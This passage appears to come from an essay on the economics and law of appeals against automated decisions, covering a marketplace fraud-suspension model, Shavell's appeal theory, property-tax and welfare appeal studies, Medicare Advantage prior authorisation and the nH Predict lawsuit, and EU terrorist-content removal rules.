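Checking every flagged seller takes staff. If each check costs *c*, prior review and automatic later review both cost *c* more per flagged seller, so their ranking relative to each other doesn't change. Checking only appeals is cheaper, because only 4% of flagged sellers are honest and successful on appeal. But in the first row of the table, automatic review would remain the better choice until a check cost about $860. This assumes that the marketplace counts its sellers' losses as heavily as its own costs, which a company may not do unless a law or liability rule requires it to.

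Capacity can matter more than cost. Suppose the marketplace flags 100 sellers a day and its staff can check 80. After 30 days there is a backlog of 600, and a newly flagged seller waits an extra 7.5 working days. Prior review then costs $875 per case instead of $500, and automatic later review costs $175 instead of $100. To stop the queue from growing, the marketplace could check a random 80 sellers a day and leave the other 20 suspended. That would cost an average of $280 per case, still much less than relying on appeals, although it would be hard on the 20. The tribunals face a similar problem. *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24*, a report by England's health care regulator, the CQC, predicts that the Mental Health Bill 2025 will bring a major increase in the tribunals' work, partly because the bill makes automatic hearings much more frequent for some patients.

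Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly uphold one in ten suspensions of honest sellers, prior review costs $600 and automatic later review $190. If they also clear one in ten fraudulent sellers, who then trade for another 30 days, both costs rise by $150. Neither kind of mistake changes the ranking here.

Sudden losses change the calculation more, because the harm does not grow by the day. If a bank suspects that a thief ordered a $1,200 transfer that will leave within the hour, prior review costs an average of $600 at *p* = 0.5, whether it takes two hours or ten days. The bank should therefore compare the review time, *T*, with the time the transfer would leave and the day an honest customer's rent is due, instead of multiplying *T* by a daily rate.

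Appeals are much less useful against a measure that nobody can undo. Suppose the marketplace deletes a suspended seller's customer ratings, which took years to collect and are worth $1,500 to an honest seller. This adds $750 to the cost of acting first for any value of *r*, because a successful appeal reopens the account but doesn't restore the ratings. Automatic later review now costs $850, which is more than prior review costs. The marketplace could avoid this by hiding the ratings and deleting them only after a review. Irreversible harm can also be a reason to act first, for example if the seller's heaters catch fire.

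### Shavell's theory of appeals

Most organisations wait for people to appeal instead of checking every case afterwards. Shavell (1995) gives the best-known economic argument for this in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. He starts from the fact that people often know when a decision about them is wrong. If those who were wronged appeal and the others don't, the higher tribunal hears only a fraction of cases and still corrects many errors. This can be cheaper than making every first decision more carefully. The argument also explains why the losing party starts the appeal, instead of the tribunal choosing which cases to reopen.

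Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) states the condition in a few symbols. Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, *R*<sub>n</sub> what they can expect if it was right, and *c* now the cost of appealing. Only wronged people appeal if

*R*<sub>c</sub> > *c* > *R*<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose an account is worth $1,000. An honest seller has an 80% chance of winning it back and a fraudulent one has a 10% chance, so an appeal is worth $800 to the honest seller and $100 to the fraudulent one. If an appeal takes $20 worth of time, both will appeal. Adding a $150 fee would deter only the fraudulent seller. If an appeal instead required a lawyer and cost $900, neither would appeal, and a $300 subsidy would bring in only the honest seller.

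Edward Schwartz objected to Shavell's assumption that appeal judges ignore what the appeal itself reveals. If only wronged people appealed, a judge could reverse every decision without reading the file, but then everybody would have a reason to appeal. Shavell replied that a judge who cited the mere fact of an appeal as a reason to reverse would be acting improperly. That is a fair answer for courts, but companies have no such tradition. A support team under pressure might well restore every account whose owner complains, and fraudsters would complain too once they noticed.

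A more practical weakness of the fee is that a seller who has lost her income may not have $150, while a successful fraudster does. Shavell's 1995 article does consider people who differ from one another or are unsure whether an error occurred, but the simple condition works only if *c* is roughly the same burden for everyone.

Appeals may also improve first decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that decision-makers take more care to avoid bad decisions when they expect people to appeal them. When software makes the decisions, the prospect of appeals might still make the manager who sets its threshold more careful. At an appeal rate of 8%, though, the manager has little reason to take more care, and some managers may take less because they assume someone else will catch the errors.

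Even well-informed people may appeal too rarely. Shavell (2010) points out that a reversal may benefit society in ways that it doesn't benefit the appellant, for instance by making new law. Similarly, a seller who finds a fault in the fraud software might free 3,000 others by appealing, but she weighs the cost of the appeal only against the value of her own account.

### Who appeals and who doesn't

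Shavell's argument works best if the people who lost the most are the most likely to appeal. Property taxes are a good way to test this because assessors value homes largely by formula, any owner can appeal, and sale prices later show which homes were overvalued, including those whose owners never appealed.

*My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) studied property tax appeals in Dallas County, Texas, where filing is free. In 2020, about 70% of the appeals that owners filed themselves succeeded, and the average saving was $485 in the first year. Even so, only 17% of households appealed. The rate was 42% for homes worth more than $500,000 and 9% for homes worth less than $100,000, although cheaper homes are the ones that tend to be over-assessed in the United States.

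People responded to incentives much as Shavell assumes. Nathan and colleagues used a cap in Texas tax law, above which a lower valuation saves the owner nothing, and found that an extra $100 of expected savings raised the probability of an appeal by about 2 percentage points. They also mailed filing instructions to 50,394 randomly chosen households. The more helpful version, which included an argument the owner could copy into the form, raised the appeal rate by 5 percentage points among households that received and read it, from a base of just under 9%. From these results they estimate that the hassle of filing deters people as much as a cost of at least $232 would.

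This supports the theory's logic but undermines its result. The same percentage error costs the owner of an expensive home more money, so that owner has more reason to appeal. The owner of a cheap home may be paying a less fair tax and still reasonably decide that $150 isn't worth the trouble of appealing.

Money doesn't fully explain who appeals. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) found that Black and Hispanic homeowners in Indianapolis were 16% less likely to appeal than others, even though they expected larger savings and were more likely to say they wanted to appeal. Only 40% of them knew they could, compared with 64% of other homeowners. The researchers also promised some owners a payment if an appeal saved them less than $75. Among Black and Hispanic owners, this raised filing by 14 percentage points more than a step-by-step guide did, but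 it had no such effect on other owners. The researchers conclude that minority owners expected the county to treat them unfairly.

That expectation seems to have been right. The help and incentives led both groups to appeal more, but only non-minority owners won more reductions. In a separate test, assessors were less likely to answer minority owners who wrote asking for help. In the marketplace model, *r* counts sellers who appeal and get a correction, so a campaign that doubles appeals may leave *r* unchanged if reviewers are biased.

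*Seeking Justice* (Lens, 2009) reports earlier findings that fewer than 1% of welfare recipients appealed in Texas and Wisconsin, and 21% in New York City. Lens interviewed 34 recipients in Suffolk County, a suburban part of New York State, 14 of whom had not appealed. Those 14 often knew that the agency had made a mistake and that they could appeal, but they saw the hearing as part of the same inflexible bureaucracy. Almost all of those who did appeal had encouragement from friends, relatives or local organisations. Fear also plays a part, because recipients depend on the caseworkers they would be complaining about. Lens found many of the interviewees through legal services and charities, so people who had never heard of appeals were probably under-represented.

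Recipients in New York City appealed far more often than those in Suffolk County and also won more often, 81% of the time compared with 43%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low appeal rate keeps out weak cases. The city may have made more mistakes, but the figures don't show that the people who didn't appeal in Suffolk County had nothing to complain about.

Others can hardly file at all. *Challenges of Disability Applications and Appeals among LA's Homeless* describes people without a reliable postal address, computer or phone, some of whom run out of prepaid minutes while they wait on hold. (*Challenges of Disability Applications and Appeals among LA’s Homeless* also reports wrong or conflicting information from staff.)

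Better information helps some people. In *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025), homeowners changed their decisions when they learned how much they could expect to save, but not when they learned how many similar households appealed. This is still compatible with Lens's interviews, because a friend who has won a hearing offers advice and company, not just evidence that other people appeal. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026), 645 Dallas households received a website with instructions and evidence, and a random half also received an AI chatbot. The chatbot raised the share who filed without a human agent from 41% to 51%. The gain was smaller among less-advantaged households, so the chatbot may have widened the gap between them and other households.

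These differences matter even when the overall appeal rate looks acceptable. Suppose 80 of 100 wronged sellers lose $10 a day and 20 lose $60, so the average is still $20. If 70% of the first group appeal successfully and none of the second do, *r* is 0.56, the point at which the marketplace seemed to break even. But later review actually costs $748 per flagged seller, about 50% more than prior review, because the sellers who lose most stay suspended for 100 days.

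Cook County's property assessments allow a comparison between appeals and better first decisions. In Chicago, the new valuation model removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes. Liu found almost the same improvement in the values after appeals, so appeals neither undid the gain nor noticeably added to it. Appeals can't be relied on to correct errors that affect people who rarely appeal, though Shavell may be right that they are often a cheap way to correct errors.

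### What a sum of harms leaves out

In the model, a hearing is valuable only for the errors it corrects. Many people disagree. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems that differed at random in their error rates and safeguards. Offering human review after a rejection made people 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Review mattered about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, though it should have mattered more at 30% if people valued it only as a way to fix mistakes.

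The finding is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Respondents may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many errors, and the choices were hypothetical, so appealing involved no delay or effort. But Lens also found that welfare recipients cared about being able to present their case fully to an impartial person, as well as about winning.

The calculation can include the value of being heard before a suspension. In the original example, automatic review after suspension costs $400 less per seller than prior review, so the chance to speak first would have to be worth more than $400 on average to reverse the ranking. That seems high for a marketplace account but far too low for a parent about to lose a child to foster care. An employee who checks every suspended seller's logs without contacting the seller may correct the errors, but still hasn't heard anyone.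 Inviting each seller to send a statement would address this at little cost.

A deeper objection is that harms to different people shouldn't simply be added together. If a fraudulent seller takes $10 from each of ten buyers a day, in the model this is five times as bad as an honest seller losing $20 a day. But an uncorrected suspension costs that one honest seller $2,000 over 100 days, perhaps several months' rent, and no buyer loses anything close to that. She could reasonably object to losing her home to save many strangers $10 each.

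One answer is to limit what any one person can lose before comparing totals. The marketplace could decide that no seller may lose more than $200 without a review. Automatic review within ten days would guarantee this. The marketplace would then choose the cheapest procedure that stays within that limit. Refusing to add up harms across people at all is hard to defend, because a reviewer who can help either one seller facing a loss of $2,000 or fifty facing losses of $1,900 each should surely help the fifty.

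Defenders of adding the costs together can also argue that everyone gains from a procedure with a low total cost, since nobody knows in advance whether they'll be the cheated buyer or the suspended seller. This argument is persuasive when errors are more or less random, but it fails if the software keeps flagging the same people, such as sellers with foreign bank accounts, who are then repeatedly harmed by a procedure that mostly protects others. These people have a good claim to be heard before the marketplace suspends them, even if that raises the total cost.

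## Faster appeals for urgent cases: health insurance

In the marketplace model, every seller waited ten days for a review, although some were losing six times as much a day as others. An expedited track would let the sellers with the larger losses go first. US health insurers already have such a track, with its own deadlines, a medical test for urgency and a rule about whose judgment the insurer must accept.

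Many of the disputes begin with prior authorisation, where an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor or hospital gets its approval first. It is most widespread in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), 99% of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for at least some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care that patients don't need. Traditional Medicare, the government-run version, saved about $650 million over four years by requiring it for regular non-emergency ambulance trips.

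Software can approve a request that meets the insurer's criteria, pass a doubtful one to a nurse or doctor, or predict how much care a patient will need. One predictive tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. If an employee relies on that estimate to end her coverage, the decision is automated even if a doctor signs it. Since January 2026, traditional Medicare has also been testing AI for prior authorisation of a few services in six states.

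### The deadlines in 2026

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has had surgery for a broken hip, and the hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, where therapists would help her walk again. Her insurer's software predicts that she can manage at home, and the insurer refuses to cover the stay. If she appeals, how long she waits for a decision depends on whether her case is treated as urgent.

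| Stage | Standard | Expedited |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's first decision | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Appeal to the insurer | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Independent reviewer | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Longest total | 67 days | 9 days |

The seven-day limit replaced a 14-day limit on 1 January 2026. *Insurers must approve care more quickly, but providers seek lasting changes* (Southwick, 2026) reports that hospitals and doctors still want further improvements. Insurers must also give a specific reason for each refusal (TechTarget). The deadlines for appeals come from *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan* and *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, two guides by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The totals leave out the time the patient takes to file the appeal, which can be up to 65 days, and the time it takes to send documents between offices.

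All the appeal deadlines are maximums, and the insurer and the reviewer must decide as quickly as the patient's health requires. A patient who will deteriorate by the next evening can therefore argue that 72 hours is too long. The arrangement combines a fixed rule with a flexible standard, so the insurer can't take the full period when it knows the patient can't wait.

If the insurer upholds any part of its refusal on appeal, it must send the case to the independent reviewer, a company under contract to CMS, even if she doesn't ask. C2C Innovative Solutions' *Medicare Health Plan Reconsideration Procedures Manual* (2026) assigns questions of medical necessity to board-certified physicians, while other staff decide whether the plan covers a service at all. She can appeal further, but the later stages are much less useful in an emergency. CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* shows no statutory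 time limit for the Medicare Appeals Council, one of the higher levels.

### Who decides that a case is urgent

Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, an appeal qualifies for the expedited track if waiting for the standard deadline could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or chance of recovering as fully as possible. The chance of recovery matters for the woman with the broken hip, who is in no danger of dying but may never walk properly again if she spends a month in bed before her therapy starts.

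The test for urgency compares a patient's condition with the length of the standard procedure, so shortening that procedure is one way to reduce the number of urgent cases. Before 2026, a patient whose condition would worsen seriously after ten days qualified for an expedited first decision, because the standard one could take 14 days. Now the standard decision takes at most seven days, so she no longer qualifies. If the insurer refuses her request, she still qualifies for an expedited appeal, because a standard appeal could take 30 days.

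Either the patient or a physician can ask for the faster track. If the patient asks without a physician's support, the insurer decides whether she meets the test. If it refuses, it must tell her promptly, confirm the refusal in writing within three days and handle the case on the standard track, counting from the day it received her request. She can complain, or ask again with a physician's support. If a physician makes or supports the request and indicates that she meets the test, the insurer must grant it. The physician doesn't have to be in the insurer's network, and the insurer may not punish or threaten a physician for helping her. FindLaw reproduces a nearly identical rule for first decisions.

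Letting the physician decide whether a case is urgent makes sense because the insurer usually gains from delay and knows less about the patient's condition. But it helps most when patients can see a physician quickly. A hospital patient can ask one during the morning round, whereas someone at home may wait a week for an appointment, more than twice the expedited deadline.

The rule also excludes disputes over payment for care that the patient has already received. Suppose the woman's family pays for the nursing facility from its savings rather than wait. Her health is then safe, but the insurer has 60 days to decide an appeal over the bill, and the family may run out of money well before that. The rule defines urgency in purely medical terms, which makes it easier to certify but leaves out some of the losses that grow fastest.

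### When care is about to end

Insurers often approve a stay for a limited time and then decide whether to extend it. If the woman has been in the nursing facility for 16 days and the insurer thinks she should go home, she should get a written notice at least two days before her coverage ends. She can then use a separate fast appeal, described in CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. If she asks in time, her case goes directly to an independent reviewer instead of the insurer.

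But she has little time. ElderLawAnswers, a legal information site, advises patients to file by noon on the day before coverage ends. If she gets the notice on Tuesday afternoon and her coverage ends on Thursday, she has until noon on Wednesday to understand the notice, reach her doctor and make the call. If she misses the deadline, she can still request an expedited appeal.

According to FindLaw, a patient who files a fast appeal keeps her coverage only until the time given in the notice, unless the reviewer reverses the insurer's decision. If she stays in the facility and loses, she may have to pay for the extra days herself. If a day costs $400 and the answer comes two days after her coverage ends, she risks $800. A cautious patient with little money may go home even if she is likely to win. The insurer could cover those two days for everyone who appeals in time. It would lose $800 on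 each patient whose appeal failed, which is small compared with the harm of sending home someone who can't yet walk to the bathroom.

### What the figures say about wrong refusals

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests and wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of them, according to KFF, which used data the insurers report to CMS. The newest figures on care after a hospital stay come from the inspector general of the US health department, who examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. These insurers cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members (PALTmed, 2026).

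| Type of care | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The first three columns for June 2024 are from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which summarises the inspector general's two reports. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate, which gives the share of refusals that are reversed. This share is small even where nearly every appeal succeeds.

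The 95% is the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed, not the share of all refusals that were wrong. Of every 100 refused admissions to a nursing facility, patients or their doctors appealed 18, and the insurers reversed 17 of those. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if the 82 refusals that nobody appealed were all correct, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

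Even the 17% isn't a firm minimum. Some first requests lack a document that the doctor supplies on appeal, so the refusal may have been reasonable at the time. KFF points out that insurers may also prefer to reverse a refusal before it reaches the independent reviewer, because their public quality rating suffers if the reviewer disagrees with them.

An audit can measure the errors directly. In 2022 the inspector general published an expert review of refused requests, which found that 13% of the refusals were errors, according to APTA (2022), an association of physical therapists. The causes included clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't use, demands for unnecessary documents, and mistakes in both manual and computerised review. In every year from 2019 to 2024, insurers reversed roughly 80% of the refusals that people appealed. This is compatible with a 13% error rate because people appealed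 few refusals. In 2019 they appealed 7.5%, so insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals. If 13% were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the errors.

The audit covered all kinds of care, and refusals of nursing care may well be worse. The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that some patients were refused care they needed and raises concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed. The refusal rate ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another, and it was 40% for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, while insurers that decided requests themselves refused 11%. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.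 UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

A company that reverses 99.7% of appealed refusals is either refusing many people it should accept or conceding appeals without much examination. Either way, the outcome depends largely on whether somebody appeals, and many patients don't, for reasons including ignorance and distrust. The insurer has little financial reason to change this. The average nursing stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, so a refusal that nobody appeals can save a great deal.

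The evidence is less clear for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, because insurers upheld most of the refusals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the overturn rate for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. Differences in which patients appeal could hardly explain all of this variation. Some insurers probably make worse first decisions than others, and some are probably less willing to review them.

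Automatic referral to an independent reviewer, on paper the strongest part of the procedure, affects very few of these cases because it happens only after a patient has appealed and lost. Patients appeal 18 of every 100 refused nursing admissions, and 17 of those refusals are reversed, so the reviewer sees about one refusal in a hundred. CMS could send the reviewer a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, which would reveal the error rate and help some of those patients. The inspector general recommended a more modest step, regularly collecting data on individual requests, and CMS did not say whether it agreed. However, CMS is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to require it of all plans in 2027.

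Even patients who win their appeal have to wait for care. An initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge for the hospital bed during that time.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over the nH Predict tool. One patient, 91-year-old Gene Lokken of Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that the company let the tool override doctors and relied on patients being too ill or too poorly informed to appeal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*.

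According to the complaint, about 0.2% of refused patients appealed, and 90% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The complaint is best known for presenting the 90% figure as the tool's error rate, but that figure covers only refusals that were appealed. On these figures, about 18 of every 10,000 refused patients won an appeal, so appeals were a very weak check on the tool.

The news site STAT reported that managers wanted employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted. UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Both could be partly true, since a guide that employees are barely allowed to depart from works much like a decision. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after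 it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the company introduced both at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the increase.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. They do not directly concern whether the decisions were medically right, so a ruling for either side would not necessarily show whether the predictions were accurate.

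The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised the tool. UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool. That makes sense for a dispute about a contractual promise, but it means the families can't rerun Lokken's prediction on corrected data.

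The order also shows why naviHealth's refusal rates are weak evidence about nH Predict. The contractor refused 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, higher rates than when insurers decided requests themselves. But UnitedHealth gave the court sworn evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for either kind of care, and the families offered no evidence against this.

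UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations. The company had asked for permission to amend its answer in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), dated 10 August, and the court agreed on 1 September. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of that day also gave the families' experts until 14 October and asked both sides to propose further extensions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 21 May, had given the families until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but those dates may be pushed back.

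Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. A trial in late 2027 would come more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended. Lawsuits can expose how a tool works and compensate families, but they are too slow to replace a three-day appeal.

### Colorado's act on AI in coverage decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) regulates the first decision rather than the appeal. The governor signed it on 2 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to health insurers and their contractors when they use AI to judge whether care is necessary (utilisation review), including for prior authorisation. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, the lawsuit that has delayed Colorado's general act on automated decisions doesn't affect this law.

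Under the act, AI may speed up approvals, but an insurer may not refuse care as medically unnecessary solely on the output of an AI system. A licensed clinician or other regulated professional who is competent in the clinical issues must review and approve the refusal. This division of work is sensible because a wrong refusal can damage a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Most requests are also approved, so in Medicare Advantage, human review of every refusal would have meant 4.1 million reviews in 2024, compared with 52.8 million if every request were reviewed.

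The system must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. The rule against relying solely on group data is easy to meet, since any tool that matches a patient with similar ones uses at least her age and diagnosis. The requirement to consider her own history and circumstances is stricter, because it includes the circumstances her doctor describes. If the doctor of the woman with the broken hip writes that she lives alone on the third floor, a tool that cannot use this information would probably not comply.

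The value of the clinician's approval depends on how carefully the clinician reviews the claim. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system that allegedly let its licensed doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. Colorado's act doesn't say how long a review should take or which records the clinician must read. Insurers do have to keep audit logs and tell state authorities at which points they use AI and how people supervise it, so a regulator could look for reviews that brief. The act gives patients no right to see those disclosures.

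The act creates no new appeal and sets no deadline. It will probably do little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans, as the families suing UnitedHealth found. Those patients have to rely on federal rules. Since 2024, one has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, whether a person or a program applies them. Another requires insurers to publish, from 2026, how many requests they approve, refuse, and approve after appeal.

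### When most cases are marked urgent

An expedited track is fast because most people aren't on it. Suppose a reviewer receives nine appeals a day, arriving at random times, and can decide ten a day on average, though some take longer than others. When she finishes a case, she takes the next urgent one, turning to ordinary cases only when no urgent ones are waiting.

If *u* is the share of cases marked urgent, the average wait in days before she starts on an urgent case is

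0.09 / (1 − 0.9*u*).

The 0.09 is the average time, in days, that a new case waits for the reviewer to finish her current one. She is busy 90% of the time, and when she is, the current case needs another tenth of a day on average. The term in brackets is the share of her time that urgent cases leave free. An ordinary case waits ten times as long as an urgent one because all the other cases go first and only a tenth of her time is spare.

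| Share marked urgent | Wait if urgent | Wait if ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 days | 0.99 days |
| 50% | 0.16 days | 1.64 days |
| 80% | 0.32 days | 3.2 days |
| 100% | 0.9 days | – |

The average wait over all cases is 0.9 days in every row, because marking a case urgent moves the waiting to other patients without adding any time for reviews. If one patient in ten is in danger, she waits 0.10 days when the other nine are honest and 0.9 days when they all claim to be in danger too.

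Doctors have more reason to exaggerate urgency as more of their colleagues do it. When 10% of cases are marked urgent, the label shortens a patient's wait by 0.89 days. When 80% are, it shortens the wait by 2.9 days, and patients whose doctors still honestly label their cases as ordinary wait ten times as long as those marked urgent. A doctor might reasonably decide that honesty has become unfair to the patient. A few exaggerated claims can therefore quickly lead to so many that the label no longer identifies urgent cases.

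A doctor who certifies urgency in Medicare Advantage is independent of the insurer but not of the patient. The doctor wants the patient to get care quickly, and a hospital may also want to free the bed. Neither sees the patients who wait longer as a result. A certifier with no stake in the case would be stricter, and wouldn't need to be perfect. Suppose everyone claims urgency, and the certifier recognises all the real emergencies but wrongly accepts a fifth of the other claims. Then 28% of cases are treated as urgent, and those patients wait 0.12 days instead of 0.9. But if the certifier takes a day to answer, the patients in danger are worse off than with no priority system. The doctor's certification has the great advantage of avoiding this delay, because it can arrive with the appeal.

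Penalties for false claims of urgency are hard to design because the medical test is about risk. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of lasting damage from a month's delay, the case is urgent, even though four out of five such patients will be fine. A regulator that punished doctors whenever the patient was unharmed would be wrong in most of these cases, and careful doctors would stop certifying them. Penalties should therefore be for statements the doctor knew were false. Someone other than the insurer should impose them, which is why the federal ban on retaliation by insurers is right. A regulator could compare doctors who have similar patients and read a sample of the certificates from any who call nearly every case urgent.

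More capacity shortens the wait for both groups. If the reviewer could decide 11 cases a day instead of ten, and 80% were still marked urgent, the ordinary wait would fall from 3.2 days to 1.2 and the urgent wait from 0.32 to 0.22. At 12 cases a day, everyone would wait 0.25 days without any priority system, so there would be much less to gain from exaggerating urgency. But a patient in real danger would still wait less with ten cases a day and honest labels, as in the first row of the table, than with 12 a day and no labels.

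An insurer should therefore continue to accept a doctor's certificate as evidence of urgency, leave checks for abuse to the regulator, and hire enough reviewers to keep the wait for ordinary appeals tolerable. Outside medicine, there is often no professional who can certify urgency, but a document can sometimes show it. For example, a tenant whose bank has blocked her rent payment can send a lease showing the due date, which an employee can check in two minutes.

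## Removing online content quickly and hearing the appeal later

A lease or a doctor's certificate can move an urgent case ahead of others if somebody reads it. Large online platforms remove too many posts for employees to review each one first. Suppose software flags a million posts a day and an employee needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all before removal would take 50,000 hours a day, or 6,250 people working eight-hour shifts. If the platform removes the posts at once and checks only those whose authors appeal, say 2%, it needs 125 people.

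Waiting to remove a post can also do harm that removing it later can't repair. A video calling for an attack, or an intimate picture posted by a former partner, may reach thousands of people in an evening, and some of them keep copies. Other removals are less urgent. A platform that mistakes a breastfeeding photo posted ten years ago for pornography gains almost nothing by deleting it within a minute, but its software treats urgent and less urgent posts the same way because that is cheaper. Some laws also set short deadlines for removing content, but usually set longer deadlines, or none, for restoring it.

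### One hour for terrorist content

Under the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a hosting service to remove such content within one hour. According to the law journal eucrim, the deadline is short because the content does most harm in the first hours after it appears. A service that systematically misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Journalism, art and research don't count as terrorist content, but an hour leaves little time to argue with the authority about a reporter's purpose. If the order contains an obvious error, the service can ask for clarification, and the hour starts when it receives the answer.

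A person whose lawful post is removed can ask for the reasons and challenge the removal order in a court of the country that issued it. She has a faster option if the service is based in another EU country. Within 48 hours of receiving the reasons or a copy of the order, she can ask that country's authority to examine it, and the authority must answer within 72 hours. If it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of her fundamental rights, the order lapses and the service must restore the post immediately, unless the post breaks the service's own rules.

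Five days is quick for an appeal, but she first has to know about the order. For reasons of public security, the issuing authority can forbid the service to tell her anything for six weeks, and can extend the ban by another six. The service must keep a copy of the post for at least six months, so it can still restore the post after a late appeal.

Formal removal orders are rare. The social network X removed three accounts and 12 posts in response to them in 2025, according to X's *TERREG Report 2025*. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office issued 245 orders that year, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*. It received objections to six of them, and all six succeeded. The other 239 may have been correct, but the successful objections support the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' recommendation that someone outside the issuing authority should oversee the orders. The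 agency also found that moderation of terrorist content can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers.

The German police much more often send non-binding requests. They sent about 29,800 in 2025, including some about other kinds of crime, and services complied with more than nine in ten. Requests are easier for the police but give the person who posted less protection, because a service that complies makes its own decision under its own rules. She has no order to challenge in court and no right to the 72-hour examination.

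If an authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the service must also take its own measures, which may include automatic detection. It has two weeks to answer complaints about the resulting removals. German services removed 10,562 items this way in 2025, received 42 complaints and restored seven items, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). The appeal rate was 0.4% and the overturn rate 17%. The figures for 2024 were 16,771 removals, 141 complaints and 20 restorations, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025).

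So few complaints could mean that nearly all the removals were right, since people who post bomb-making instructions seldom ask for a review. It could also mean that people whose lawful posts were removed didn't want to draw attention to themselves in a terrorism case. Only an independent check of uncontested removals could settle this. The European Commission is evaluating the regulation and has announced a revision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

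### 48 hours for intimate images

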